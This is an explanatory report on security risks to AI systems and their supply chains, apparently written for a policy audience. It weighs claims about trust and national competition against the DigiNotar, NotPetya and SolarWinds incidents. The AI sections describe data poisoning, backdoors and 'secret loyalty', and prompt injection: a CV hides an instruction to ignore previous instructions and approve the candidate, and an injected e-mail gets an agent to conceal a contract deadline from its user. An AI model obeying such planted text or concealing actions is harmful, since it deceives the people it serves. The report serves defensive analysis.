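# Security risks to AI systems and their supply chains: economic and strategic consequences

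## The parts of an AI system, the attacks on them and the argument about trust

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot depends on data, software, chips and buildings supplied by many firms. The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run such a system, together with the firms and people who provide it. Attackers can steal from this chain, tamper with it or cut it off, as they did with older kinds of software.

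Some American writers on national security argue that if AI systems prove easy to attack, people will stop trusting them, businesses will hold back from using them, and rival states, especially China, will pull ahead. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of the parts of an AI system and what an attacker can do to each.

### From the chip to the company's files

An insurance company might give its staff a chatbot to answer questions about claims. The chatbot would run on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips used for AI, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Nvidia also writes CUDA, the low-level software that lets other programs use the chips. The insurer would rent time on machines containing these chips, in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller competitor.

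Before anyone could chat with the model, a developer trained it on a very large body of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that developers commonly scrape such text from a wide range of public sources. Anyone who can edit a web page is therefore a potential supplier of training data. Developers then add smaller collections of example answers and ratings, often from paid workers at outside firms.

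Training produces the model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The insurer can pay to use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which keep their weights on their own machines and answer questions over the internet. Or it can download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, from a developer such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta. Downloads usually go through a model hub, a public site for models and datasets, and Hugging Face is the main one. A downloaded model stays the same until the insurer replaces it, while a rented model may change overnight, and the customer often cannot return to the earlier version.

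An AI system needs a lot of ordinary software besides the model's weights. PyTorch, which began at Meta, does the mathematics of training. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, runs the finished model efficiently. LangChain connects the model to documents and other programs. Each has dependencies, meaning other people's software that it needs to run. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies of a reference collection of 48 open-source projects that covers every stage from gathering data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. An insurer that only runs a finished model would need a fraction of this software, but it would still rely on many programmers it could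 not identify.

The top part of the system is whatever the insurer lets the chatbot do. If the model can only answer questions, the worst it can do is give a bad answer. If the insurer also lets it search the claims archive, read e-mail and update customer records, it becomes an AI agent, a model that acts through tools. It then needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. The makers of the mail service and the claims database also become part of the supply chain.

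NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that Australia, New Zealand and six other countries issued jointly, groups the parts of an AI system into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The agencies warn that an attacker could exploit weaknesses in any of them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify attacks by which property the victim loses: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the system or its data without permission) or availability (the service keeps running). Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme for AI but say "privacy" where most of the field says "confidentiality". *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) adds accountability, because an agent acts with permissions that once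 belonged to a person and somebody has to answer for what it does.

The most direct attack on confidentiality is to copy the weights, which gives the thief the product of the whole training run without having to pay for one. Distillation captures some of the same value without access to the weights. The copier sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, so the technique alone does not establish wrongdoing.

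Stealing credentials is a simpler way to get secrets. In August 2025 attackers obtained tokens from Drift, a business chatbot owned by the software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records, and the attackers used the tokens to enter those accounts and take data from more than seven hundred companies. They didn't have to manipulate a model, because the tokens let them pose as the chatbot. A thief can also damage the data's integrity if a stolen credential permits changes, or its availability if the credential permits deletion.

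Attacks on integrity can begin well before a customer buys an AI system. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may want to damage the model generally or to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour or access that stays inactive until a particular input or person uses it. This can take little planted text, and in one experiment 250 documents were enough. *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a more ambitious variant called a secret loyalty, in which a model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. IAPS judged ordinary backdoors already feasible but thought that the models of the time could not yet sustain the more elaborate kind of loyalty.

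Physical attacks are mainly attacks on availability. A bomb, a fire or a severed power line can stop a data centre without revealing secrets or changing a model's weights. Software attacks can do similar harm on a smaller scale. Vassilev and colleagues describe queries that force a model into unusually heavy computation, which slows the service for everyone else.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than code

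An insurer cannot reliably check a model's weights for a backdoor by reading them, testing them or rebuilding them from source, as a careful buyer might do with software.

Reading a model's weights does not show how it will behave, because the weights contain no instructions. In an ordinary program, a programmer can find the line that sends a file to a stranger, although few people will read millions of lines to look for it. A model's behaviour comes from the combined effect of billions of numbers, and Cesarano and Monperrus stress that inspection alone cannot reveal it. Researchers are developing ways to trace which internal patterns produce which behaviour, and Vassilev and colleagues list this among the proposed methods for finding backdoors.

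Testing covers only the inputs that the tester tries, and a backdoored model can behave normally until it receives its trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five words, which is far too many to test. A tester who has some idea of what the attacker wanted can narrow the search. Without that knowledge, a clean test result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

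Rebuilding is the strongest check in ordinary software. An independent party compiles the published source code under the same conditions and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If the fingerprint matches the original's, nobody added anything during the build. AI training is not repeatable in this way. Computers round off very small fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order varies with how the chips schedule their work. These differences grow over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

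The insurer can still use a hash to confirm that it received the file the developer released, but not to check whether the developer's training was clean. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker inside a legitimate training cluster. The poisoned model carries valid signatures because the legitimate system signed it. The buyer ends up trusting the signer, whereas a buyer of ordinary software could have checked the product.

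### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a model treats as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the training data, the weights or anybody's password. In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the attacker hides the text in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or an e-mail.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 to correct a comparison that many security professionals make. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website and the database runs them. Programmers learned to stop this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never treat data as a command. A language model has no such separation. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score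 CVs, and an applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or mark outside material as data, and both make the attack harder. David C doubts that any such measure will ever prevent it completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. If an attack succeeds, the possible damage depends on the tools the model can use. For the insurer's agent, the worst case is roughly what an attacker could do with direct access to the mail system and the claims database.

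Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used a public competition to try to measure the danger, with help from several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent e-mails, and a fake marketing message in the inbox instructs the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

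Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries at rate *p* would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives slightly better than even odds after eight tries at 8.5% and about 63% after two hundred tries at 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could also read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a criminal would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, and do not estimate how often such attacks happen in the real world.

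The models in that competition are now about a year old, but newer ones have not ended the problem. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was describing tools that criminals were developing for such attacks. The websites are evidence of attempted attacks, but counting the victims would require payment records.

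### The four-step argument

The fullest short statement of the link between such attacks and national power is Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* (2025), an article that the American think tank published in November of that year. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, as Lawfare's *Vinh Nguyen* records. He also founded a firm that advises executives and boards on building trust into their AI systems, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen*, so he brings both long experience of state attackers and a commercial interest in the subject. The article runs through many examples, but the reasoning comes down to four steps:

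1. Attacks on AI systems succeed.
2. People therefore trust AI less.
3. They therefore use it less, and lose income that they would otherwise have earned.
4. Adversaries, meaning rival states, therefore gain ground.

As evidence that attacks succeed, the article cites the Drift theft, the 250-document experiment, an IBM report in which 13% of organisations had suffered AI-related breaches, and OpenAI's Atlas browser, which researchers found vulnerable to prompt injection as soon as it appeared in October 2025. *Scaling Intelligence*, Nguyen's 2026 follow-up, adds a structural reason to expect more successful attacks. Companies built their credential systems for people and now issue credentials to agents, with no means of checking that an agent's actions match what its user intended. Supporting this step of the argument would require a record of attacks on working AI systems, including the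 number of systems at risk as well as the number hit. Laboratory demonstrations establish only that an attack is possible. Attacks carried out *with* AI need a separate count. The article reports that people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing e-mails, against 12% of conventional ones, but this comparison concerns AI's usefulness to attackers and doesn't show how well AI systems are protected.

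Trust here means the willingness to rely on a component or supplier without checking it each time. According to the article, most of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index name AI security among their main concerns about adopting the technology. Companies could have this concern even if no attack had occurred. To find out whether attacks reduce trust, researchers would want to observe the same people or firms before and after an incident they knew about, and see whether they added checks, withdrew permissions or dropped a supplier. If an agent returns a tidy summary that hides a contract deadline, it has harmed its user, but the user has no reason to distrust it until somebody finds out.

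Nguyen describes reduced use of AI at health-care organisations that delayed projects under stricter privacy rules, and at banks whose obligations to document their models complicate deployment. He expects companies to keep agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit both the damage agents can do and how much work they can do. Holding back has drawbacks even within security, since by the article's figures organisations that use AI extensively in their defences contain incidents 98 days faster and save about $2 million on the cost of breaches. Showing that lost trust reduces use would require comparing actual use with the use that would have occurred without the loss of trust. That comparison would have to separate out the effects of regulation, high prices and disappointing results, which also slow adoption. A customer who leaves one AI company for another reduces the first company's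 income but still uses as much AI as before.

The last step of the argument has two versions. Nguyen's follow-up gives the domestic version, in which the country that can deploy AI most deeply in the institutions that produce its economic and military strength takes the lead. A commentary in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, focuses on exports and predicts that the country the rest of the world trusts as a supplier will win the race. SecDev's *Too Big to Secure*, which recommends Nguyen's article, likewise suggests that the most trusted design may beat the fastest. Both versions need evidence that a rival gained customers or capability *because* others had pulled back. The rival's own losses also count, since Chinese systems have their own weights, dependencies and data centres to protect. Some gains don't depend on trust at all, because a state that steals a model's weights benefits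 from them even if the theft never becomes public.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Good evidence for the first step therefore cannot replace evidence for the other three.

Some executives object that stricter security would slow American companies and give an advantage to less constrained competitors, particularly in China. Nguyen replies that they misunderstand the competition, because the advantage goes to whoever can use AI widely and keep it secure. He argues that security requirements may delay premature deployments but speed up responsible adoption, since companies will not put AI into important operations until they trust it. He makes four recommendations for achieving both wide use and security. In the 2026 follow-up, he grants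 that China is building AI into its security and governance apparatus without pausing for audits. He thinks the American advantage is that open institutions can examine their own weaknesses, provided they do it before the next failure.

Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes a stronger form of the objection, that AI companies either cannot stop a determined state from stealing their systems or could do so only by slowing research so much that the protection would not be worthwhile. Brundage calls this view reasonable but still thinks that model weights, specifically, are worth protecting. He disagrees with the doomers about how much protecting AI systems would slow research, while Nguyen disagrees with the executives about whether security wins more business from cautious buyers than companies lose while the checks are under way.

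## DigiNotar, 2011: web browsers stop trusting a certificate company

DigiNotar was a small Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to forge proofs of identity for Google and many other sites. The company was bankrupt less than a month after the forgery became public. The case is a good first test of the four-step argument because people kept using the web even though trust in DigiNotar disappeared completely.

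### What a web certificate does

When someone visits a bank's website, the traffic crosses networks the bank does not control, and anyone along the way could send back a copy of the bank's login page. The browser therefore asks the site for a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can complete the encrypted connection, so an impostor without that key cannot pass off a copied page as the bank's.

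Somebody has to confirm that the key belongs to the bank. A certificate authority, or certificate company, checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the certificate with its own private key. Browser makers keep a list of the certificate companies whose signatures their browsers accept. Hundreds of companies worldwide provided certificates in 2011, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). As a rule, a browser accepted any listed company's signature for any site, so a certificate for google.com would work even if it came from a company Google had never dealt with, however carefully Google chose its own supplier.

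A site's safety thus depended on the worst-defended company on the list. As an illustration, if each of 300 companies had an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one such break-in in a given year would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. The American security firm VASCO bought it in January 2011 for €10.0 million (Lamandé, 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V*). DigiNotar sold ordinary website certificates, as well as certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services such as vehicle and property registration.

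### The break-in

Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, investigated the breach, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced the intrusion to 17 June 2011, when the intruder entered two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. The intruder then moved into the office network and by 1 July had reached the protected network, which held the eight servers that managed certificates. The intruder created the first false certificate on 10 July.

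DigiNotar protected these machines well against physical intrusion, requiring a hand scan and a PIN code to enter the room, but it protected its network poorly. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found that one username and password opened all the certificate servers, and that the password was weak enough for a computer to guess. The company kept its private signing keys in a separate hardware device, which staff activated with a smartcard. Once a key was active, the software signed requests automatically, so the intruder could tell the servers to sign without having to break the cryptography.

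Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, for names including Google, Skype, Facebook, Microsoft's update service and the CIA. The true number may be higher. The intruder controlled the servers that stored the logs, and the investigators found evidence of tampering, so a log without suspicious entries did not rule out more false certificates.

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine check that compared the certificates issued with the company's own records. It revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the incident. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

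One certificate that DigiNotar had missed was valid for any address ending in google.com. From 4 August attackers used it on a large scale against people in Iran, redirecting those who tried to reach Google to fake versions of its sites. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers probably planted false entries in the servers that translate site names into network addresses. The attackers could then capture passwords, read e-mail and use the victim's mailbox to reset passwords on other services.

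The investigators could roughly estimate the number of victims because many browsers check with the issuing company whether a certificate is still valid. Between 30 July and 29 August, DigiNotar's server returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the rest seem to have come through services that hide a user's location. The count of victims is imprecise because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not make the check. The server returned "good" even though DigiNotar had no record of issuing the certificate, because the technical standard prescribed that response for unknown serial numbers.

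The interception came to light through an extra check in Google's Chrome browser, which limited the certificates it accepted for Google's own sites. On 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was blocking Gmail.

Several traces led to Iran, including an internet address that the intruder seems to have exposed by mistake for a few seconds. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that a self-described 21-year-old hacker claimed responsibility. Many observers suspected the Iranian government because the targets were overwhelmingly people in Iran, but the published evidence does not establish who ordered the attack.

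### Who stopped trusting whom

The browser makers acted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for permanently removing the company from Firefox's list of trusted certificate companies: DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the breach for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla contrasts this with the case of Comodo, another certificate company. An intruder had obtained nine false certificates through Comodo's partners that March, but Comodo detected and contained the problem, reported it at once and stayed on the list. Mozilla had no confidence that DigiNotar had contained its breach.

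Comodo's size may have helped too. *Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, 2014) argues that a handful of certificate companies dominate the market and are "too big to fail", because a browser that rejected one would block its users from a great many sites. Mozilla does not mention size, and the two cases are not enough to show how much it mattered.

The Dutch government at first asked Mozilla to exempt the government's own DigiNotar certificates, and Mozilla agreed. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had been inside the server that managed them. At an emergency press conference in the middle of the night, the interior minister withdrew the government's trust in the company. This was the start of what van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, calls the first digital disaster in the Netherlands. On 3 September the state took over DigiNotar's operations. According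 to IEEE Spectrum, the government told citizens to go back to pen and paper for official business. Too many services relied on the government certificates to end them all immediately, so they remained formally valid until 28 September.

A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. Its parent, VASCO, had predicted that the effect on the certificate business would be minimal. In October VASCO (2011) put its expected losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, not counting possible legal claims. Finextra's *Vasco posts Q4 net income rise* shows that VASCO's revenue from continuing operations, which exclude DigiNotar, rose 56% that year to $168.1 million. These figures do not include the disruption to Dutch public offices or the harm to people in Iran whose email was read. Customers and users usually bear such harm, according to research by Asghari and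 colleagues quoted in CircleID's *A Look at the Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014).

DigiNotar's customers kept using the web. Bits of Freedom reported that the Dutch government switched to equivalent certificates from other companies. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that the attack eroded the public's trust in the whole certificate system, but they were examining computers and did not measure public opinion. Three years later, CircleID listed DigiNotar among the system's notorious failures but still described encrypted web connections as an integral part of social, political and economic life. The case shows that people can keep using a system after one of its suppliers loses all trust. Their continued use does not prove they had confidence in the system, since most people had never heard of certificate companies and had no practical alternative to the web.

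The timing also differs from that in the four-step argument, where adversaries gain because trust has fallen. Whoever intercepted the Iranian traffic gained while browsers still trusted DigiNotar, and could no longer use the certificate once that trust ended.

### Certificate Transparency

After browsers removed DigiNotar, hundreds of other companies could still issue certificates for any site. ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a blog post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, outlined a fix he was developing with his colleague Ben Laurie. Every certificate would go into a public log, browsers would require proof that it had been logged, and site owners would check the log for certificates in their names.

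A certificate company sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which ImperialViolet (2012) describes as a promise to publish the certificate soon. The site presents these timestamps with its certificate, and a browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate that lacks them. An intruder at a certificate company can still produce a false certificate, but the browser will reject it unless the intruder publishes it.

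The log's operator might also cheat, such as by deleting an entry. To guard against this, the log combines its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash remains. With four certificates, the two middle hashes are H(h₁, h₂) and H(h₃, h₄), and the top hash is the hash of those two. Changing any certificate changes the top hash. Someone checking that certificate 3 is present needs only h₄ and H(h₁, h₂) to recompute the top hash, and in a log of a billion certificates, about 30 hashes are enough. A similar calculation shows whether today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

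Suppose a bakery buys its certificates from Company A and searches the logs for its own name:

| Date of certificate | Signed by | In the bakery's records? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Company A | Yes |
| 1 June | Company A | Yes, a renewal |
| 9 June | Company B | No |

The bakery never requested a certificate from Company B, so it can demand that Company B revoke the one it issued. It can also report Company B to the browser makers, who can ask how it happened. The owner needs to know which certificates the bakery ordered but doesn't need to understand the cryptography. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) describes this as a way for owners to verify that nobody else holds a certificate for their site.

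The log does not stop a false certificate from being issued, according to RFC Editor's *RFC 6962*, the technical standard, and it helps only if somebody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate company called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Although Cloudflare is a large company with expert staff, it did not notice them for a year and a half. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that it learned of them from outsiders in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

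### Whether the repair would work for AI

An organisation that uses AI has nothing quite like the browser's list. The insurer from the earlier example might keep its own list of approved developers, or accept whatever its cloud provider offers. Hugging Face hosts models from almost anyone who opens an account, so a model's presence there is not an endorsement. DigiNotar could endanger Google even though Google had never been its customer, whereas a bad AI supplier mainly endangers those who use its products. However, an organisation can use a supplier's software without knowing it, because that software may be one of thousands of dependencies.

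Withdrawing a bad open-weight model would be harder than withdrawing a certificate. A browser checks a certificate at each new connection, and the browser's maker can send every user an update that blocks all of a company's certificates. A company that rents out a model can similarly switch it off for everyone. But an open-weight model runs on the insurer's own machines, and that copy will keep working even if the developer deletes the original and publishes a warning.

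Software that loads models could check each file's hash against a public list of hashes of bad files. But any change to the weights, including ordinary further training, would produce a new hash that isn't on the list, and the backdoor might remain. The web had a smaller version of this problem in 2011. Mozilla (2011) had to mark DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted, because if it had only removed them, another company's signature could have made them valid again.

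A public log containing the hash of every released model would help catch some attacks. A developer could spot a false release in its name, and a customer could check that it had received the same file as everyone else. Signing model files would help with the same problems. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor planted during training, because the developer would log and sign the poisoned model as its own. The bakery can recognise a false certificate by checking which certificates it ordered, but a developer has no comparable record of everything its model should do.

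A log would be more useful after somebody had found the backdoor by other means. DigiNotar could not tell which certificates were false because the intruder controlled its records. A log outside the developer's control would at least preserve the list of affected releases and their dates. If developers also recorded which existing model each new model was built from, users could trace many of the models derived from those releases.

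Whether distrust stayed with one AI supplier would depend partly on how easily customers could replace it. Certificates are nearly interchangeable. When Chrome and Mozilla decided to reject certificates that another company, Entrust, issued after November 2024, Entrust arranged to supply its customers with a competitor's certificates, as Cloudflare reported. The insurer could change models too, but the new one would answer differently, and staff would have to test it on real claims before relying on it. Changing models would not remove a fault in software that all the available models shared, such as PyTorch or CUDA.

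## NotPetya and SolarWinds: what poisoned software updates cost

DigiNotar's intruder could impersonate websites, but an intruder inside a software company can do more, because the company's updates put code directly on its customers' machines. The American government blames Russia for two large attacks of this kind. In 2017 a poisoned update to Ukrainian accounting software released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data around the world. In 2020 a poisoned update to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, gave spies access to government and business networks.

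### Why customers trust updates

Most programs contain flaws, and suppliers send out updates to correct them. Security specialists advise customers to install updates quickly, and many programs install them automatically. Few customers could examine an update themselves, and their computers usually check no more than the supplier's digital signature. As with a poisoned model, the signature will be valid if an attacker altered the file before the supplier signed it.

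The update also arrives through a connection that the customer has deliberately left open. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) describes such attacks as exploiting trust in an outside supplier to get past a network's outer defences. An attacker who breaks into one shared supplier may be able to enter ten thousand companies without breaking into each one separately.

### NotPetya, 2017

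Companies in Ukraine, including foreign firms with offices there, used a program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. One of them was the American drug maker Merck. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision by the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in Merck's later dispute with its insurers, describes the attack in detail. By mid-April 2017, attackers had gained access to the M.E.Doc developer's source code and update system, and they added a backdoor to the updates. Merck's server in Ukraine regularly checked for new versions and downloaded the altered ones. The attackers could then send commands and collect information about Merck's network, in traffic that looked like routine update checks.

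On 27 June the attackers released NotPetya, which scrambled a computer's data and left the machine unusable. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and over 40,000 in the end.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes two tools that helped NotPetya spread. EternalBlue, which the National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017, let NotPetya enter Windows computers that lacked a recent Microsoft update. Mimikatz then took administrators' passwords from the infected computer's memory, and NotPetya used them to enter computers that did have the update. Many firms reportedly put off updates because they feared disrupting their other software. Refusing updates was also unsafe, because although NotPetya had got in through the M.E.Doc update, a missing Microsoft update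 helped it spread.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes needed to recover the data. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the real aim was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices.

In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, according to the German broadcaster DW. The White House followed within hours, calling the attack part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too, according to Fortune (2018). The victims did include Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, but that is weak evidence of innocence because a self-spreading program can easily reach the country that released it.

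Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses that eight large listed companies had reported:

| Company | Reported cost | What the attack disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales, including vaccine orders |
| FedEx | $400 million | Deliveries and invoicing at its European subsidiary, TNT Express |
| Maersk | $300 million | Container shipping and port terminals |
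| Mondelez | $180 million | Food distribution |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing of consumer goods |
| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | E-mail and some sales of skin-care products |
| WPP | $15 million | Computer systems at an advertising group |

These losses add up to about $1.8 billion. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers over ten days. It still moved about 80% of its normal volume because staff did the work by hand.

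The White House put the worldwide damage from NotPetya at "billions of dollars" without a breakdown. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. A total based on Western companies' accounts would therefore leave out most of the harm. Figures for a single company can also differ. Merck reported $670 million to investors for 2017 but told its insurers that it had suffered about $1.4 billion in damage, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2023).

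### How the losses reached other companies

A manufacturer that shipped its goods with Maersk could lose money without having a single infected computer. To measure such losses, Crosignani and colleagues used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared how these firms' profits changed after the attack with how profits changed at firms of similar size in the same industry and country:

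effect = (change at connected firms) − (change at similar firms)

Suppose Maersk's customers earned $5.00 per $100 of assets before the attack and $4.00 afterwards, while similar firms' earnings rose from $5.00 to $5.30. The estimated effect would be −1.00 − 0.30, or a loss of $1.30 per $100 of assets. The comparison removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general rise in demand. It assumes the two groups' profits would have moved in parallel without the attack, and they had done so in the years before it.

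The customers' annual profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by about 1.3 percentage points relative to similar firms, a quarter of the typical firm's profits. The loss was concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, and those with five or more showed none. Crosignani and colleagues found no clear effect on the eight companies' suppliers, and none on the customers' own customers. The affected customers used up cash and borrowed more, at higher interest rates, but did not cut jobs or investment.

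Crosignani and colleagues convert this result into a downstream loss of $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost directly. They call the estimate conservative, and Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) keep the fourfold figure in the journal version. The finding that customers lost money is well supported, but the conversion to dollars is less reliable. The averages published in the earlier version imply that the customers' combined profits were about $558 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But the measured effect was 1.3 percentage points of assets, not 1.3% of profits. Applying it to the customers' combined assets of about $9.1 trillion gives about $118 billion a year, which is hard to believe for outages of a few weeks at eight suppliers. The average counts a small customer as much as a giant one, so multiplying it by total assets may badly overstate the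 loss. The fourfold multiplier is therefore not a reliable rule for other attacks.

The study also leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, private companies, hospitals and government agencies. A fall in profits does not show how the loss spread between firms. Gofman (2020), discussing the paper at a financial stability conference, lists three possible routes: lost sales, tighter credit between firms, and computer systems connected to an infected partner's.

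The most useful result for the four-step argument is that, within six months, customers had started 13% to 15% more relationships with alternative suppliers than similar firms had. In 2018 they also became more likely to drop the supplier that NotPetya had hit. Crosignani and colleagues interpret this as damage to those suppliers' reputation for reliability. It is evidence that an attack can make a company lose business, and the change lasted longer than the outage. But the customers switched to other shipping or delivery firms and did not give up computerised logistics. The business went to the victims' competitors, and nothing in the study indicates that Russian firms gained.

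### Whether insurers had to pay for a state's attack

Merck had insurance against "all risks" to its property, with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies covered damage to data and software but excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. In March 2018, a month after the White House statement, Merck's insurers raised this exclusion. In August, most of them refused to pay.

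The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. A trial court disagreed, and the Appellate Division upheld its ruling in May 2023. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges concluded that this one required military action. It did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting-software company and its civilian customers, so the courts never had to decide whether Russia was responsible. By the time of the appellate ruling, many insurers had settled, and about $700 million of coverage remained in dispute. The remaining insurers appealed to the state's Supreme Court but settled in January 2024, before it ruled.

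The law firm K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) calls this the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. Insurers responded by proposing new exclusions, so the ruling may not help a company with a newer policy. If a policy excludes state-backed attacks, a government that publicly blames another state for an attack could unintentionally help insurers refuse its own companies' claims.

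### SolarWinds, 2020

Organisations use Orion to monitor the computers and other equipment on their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site, about 33,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers used it.

The attackers tampered with Orion during the build, when software turns source code into the program that customers install. Most programmers rarely inspect this stage. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers placed a program on the build system that inserted malicious code as Orion was assembled, and they left the stored source code unchanged. A programmer who reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the altered program as its own product.

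The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months when they made a trial run in October 2019, and the poisoned updates went out between March and June 2020. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* describes how customers logged in, entered a password and waited for the update to install. The operation came to light in December 2020, when the security firm FireEye published evidence that someone had compromised SolarWinds' Orion software. FireEye had just disclosed the theft of about 300 of its own tools.

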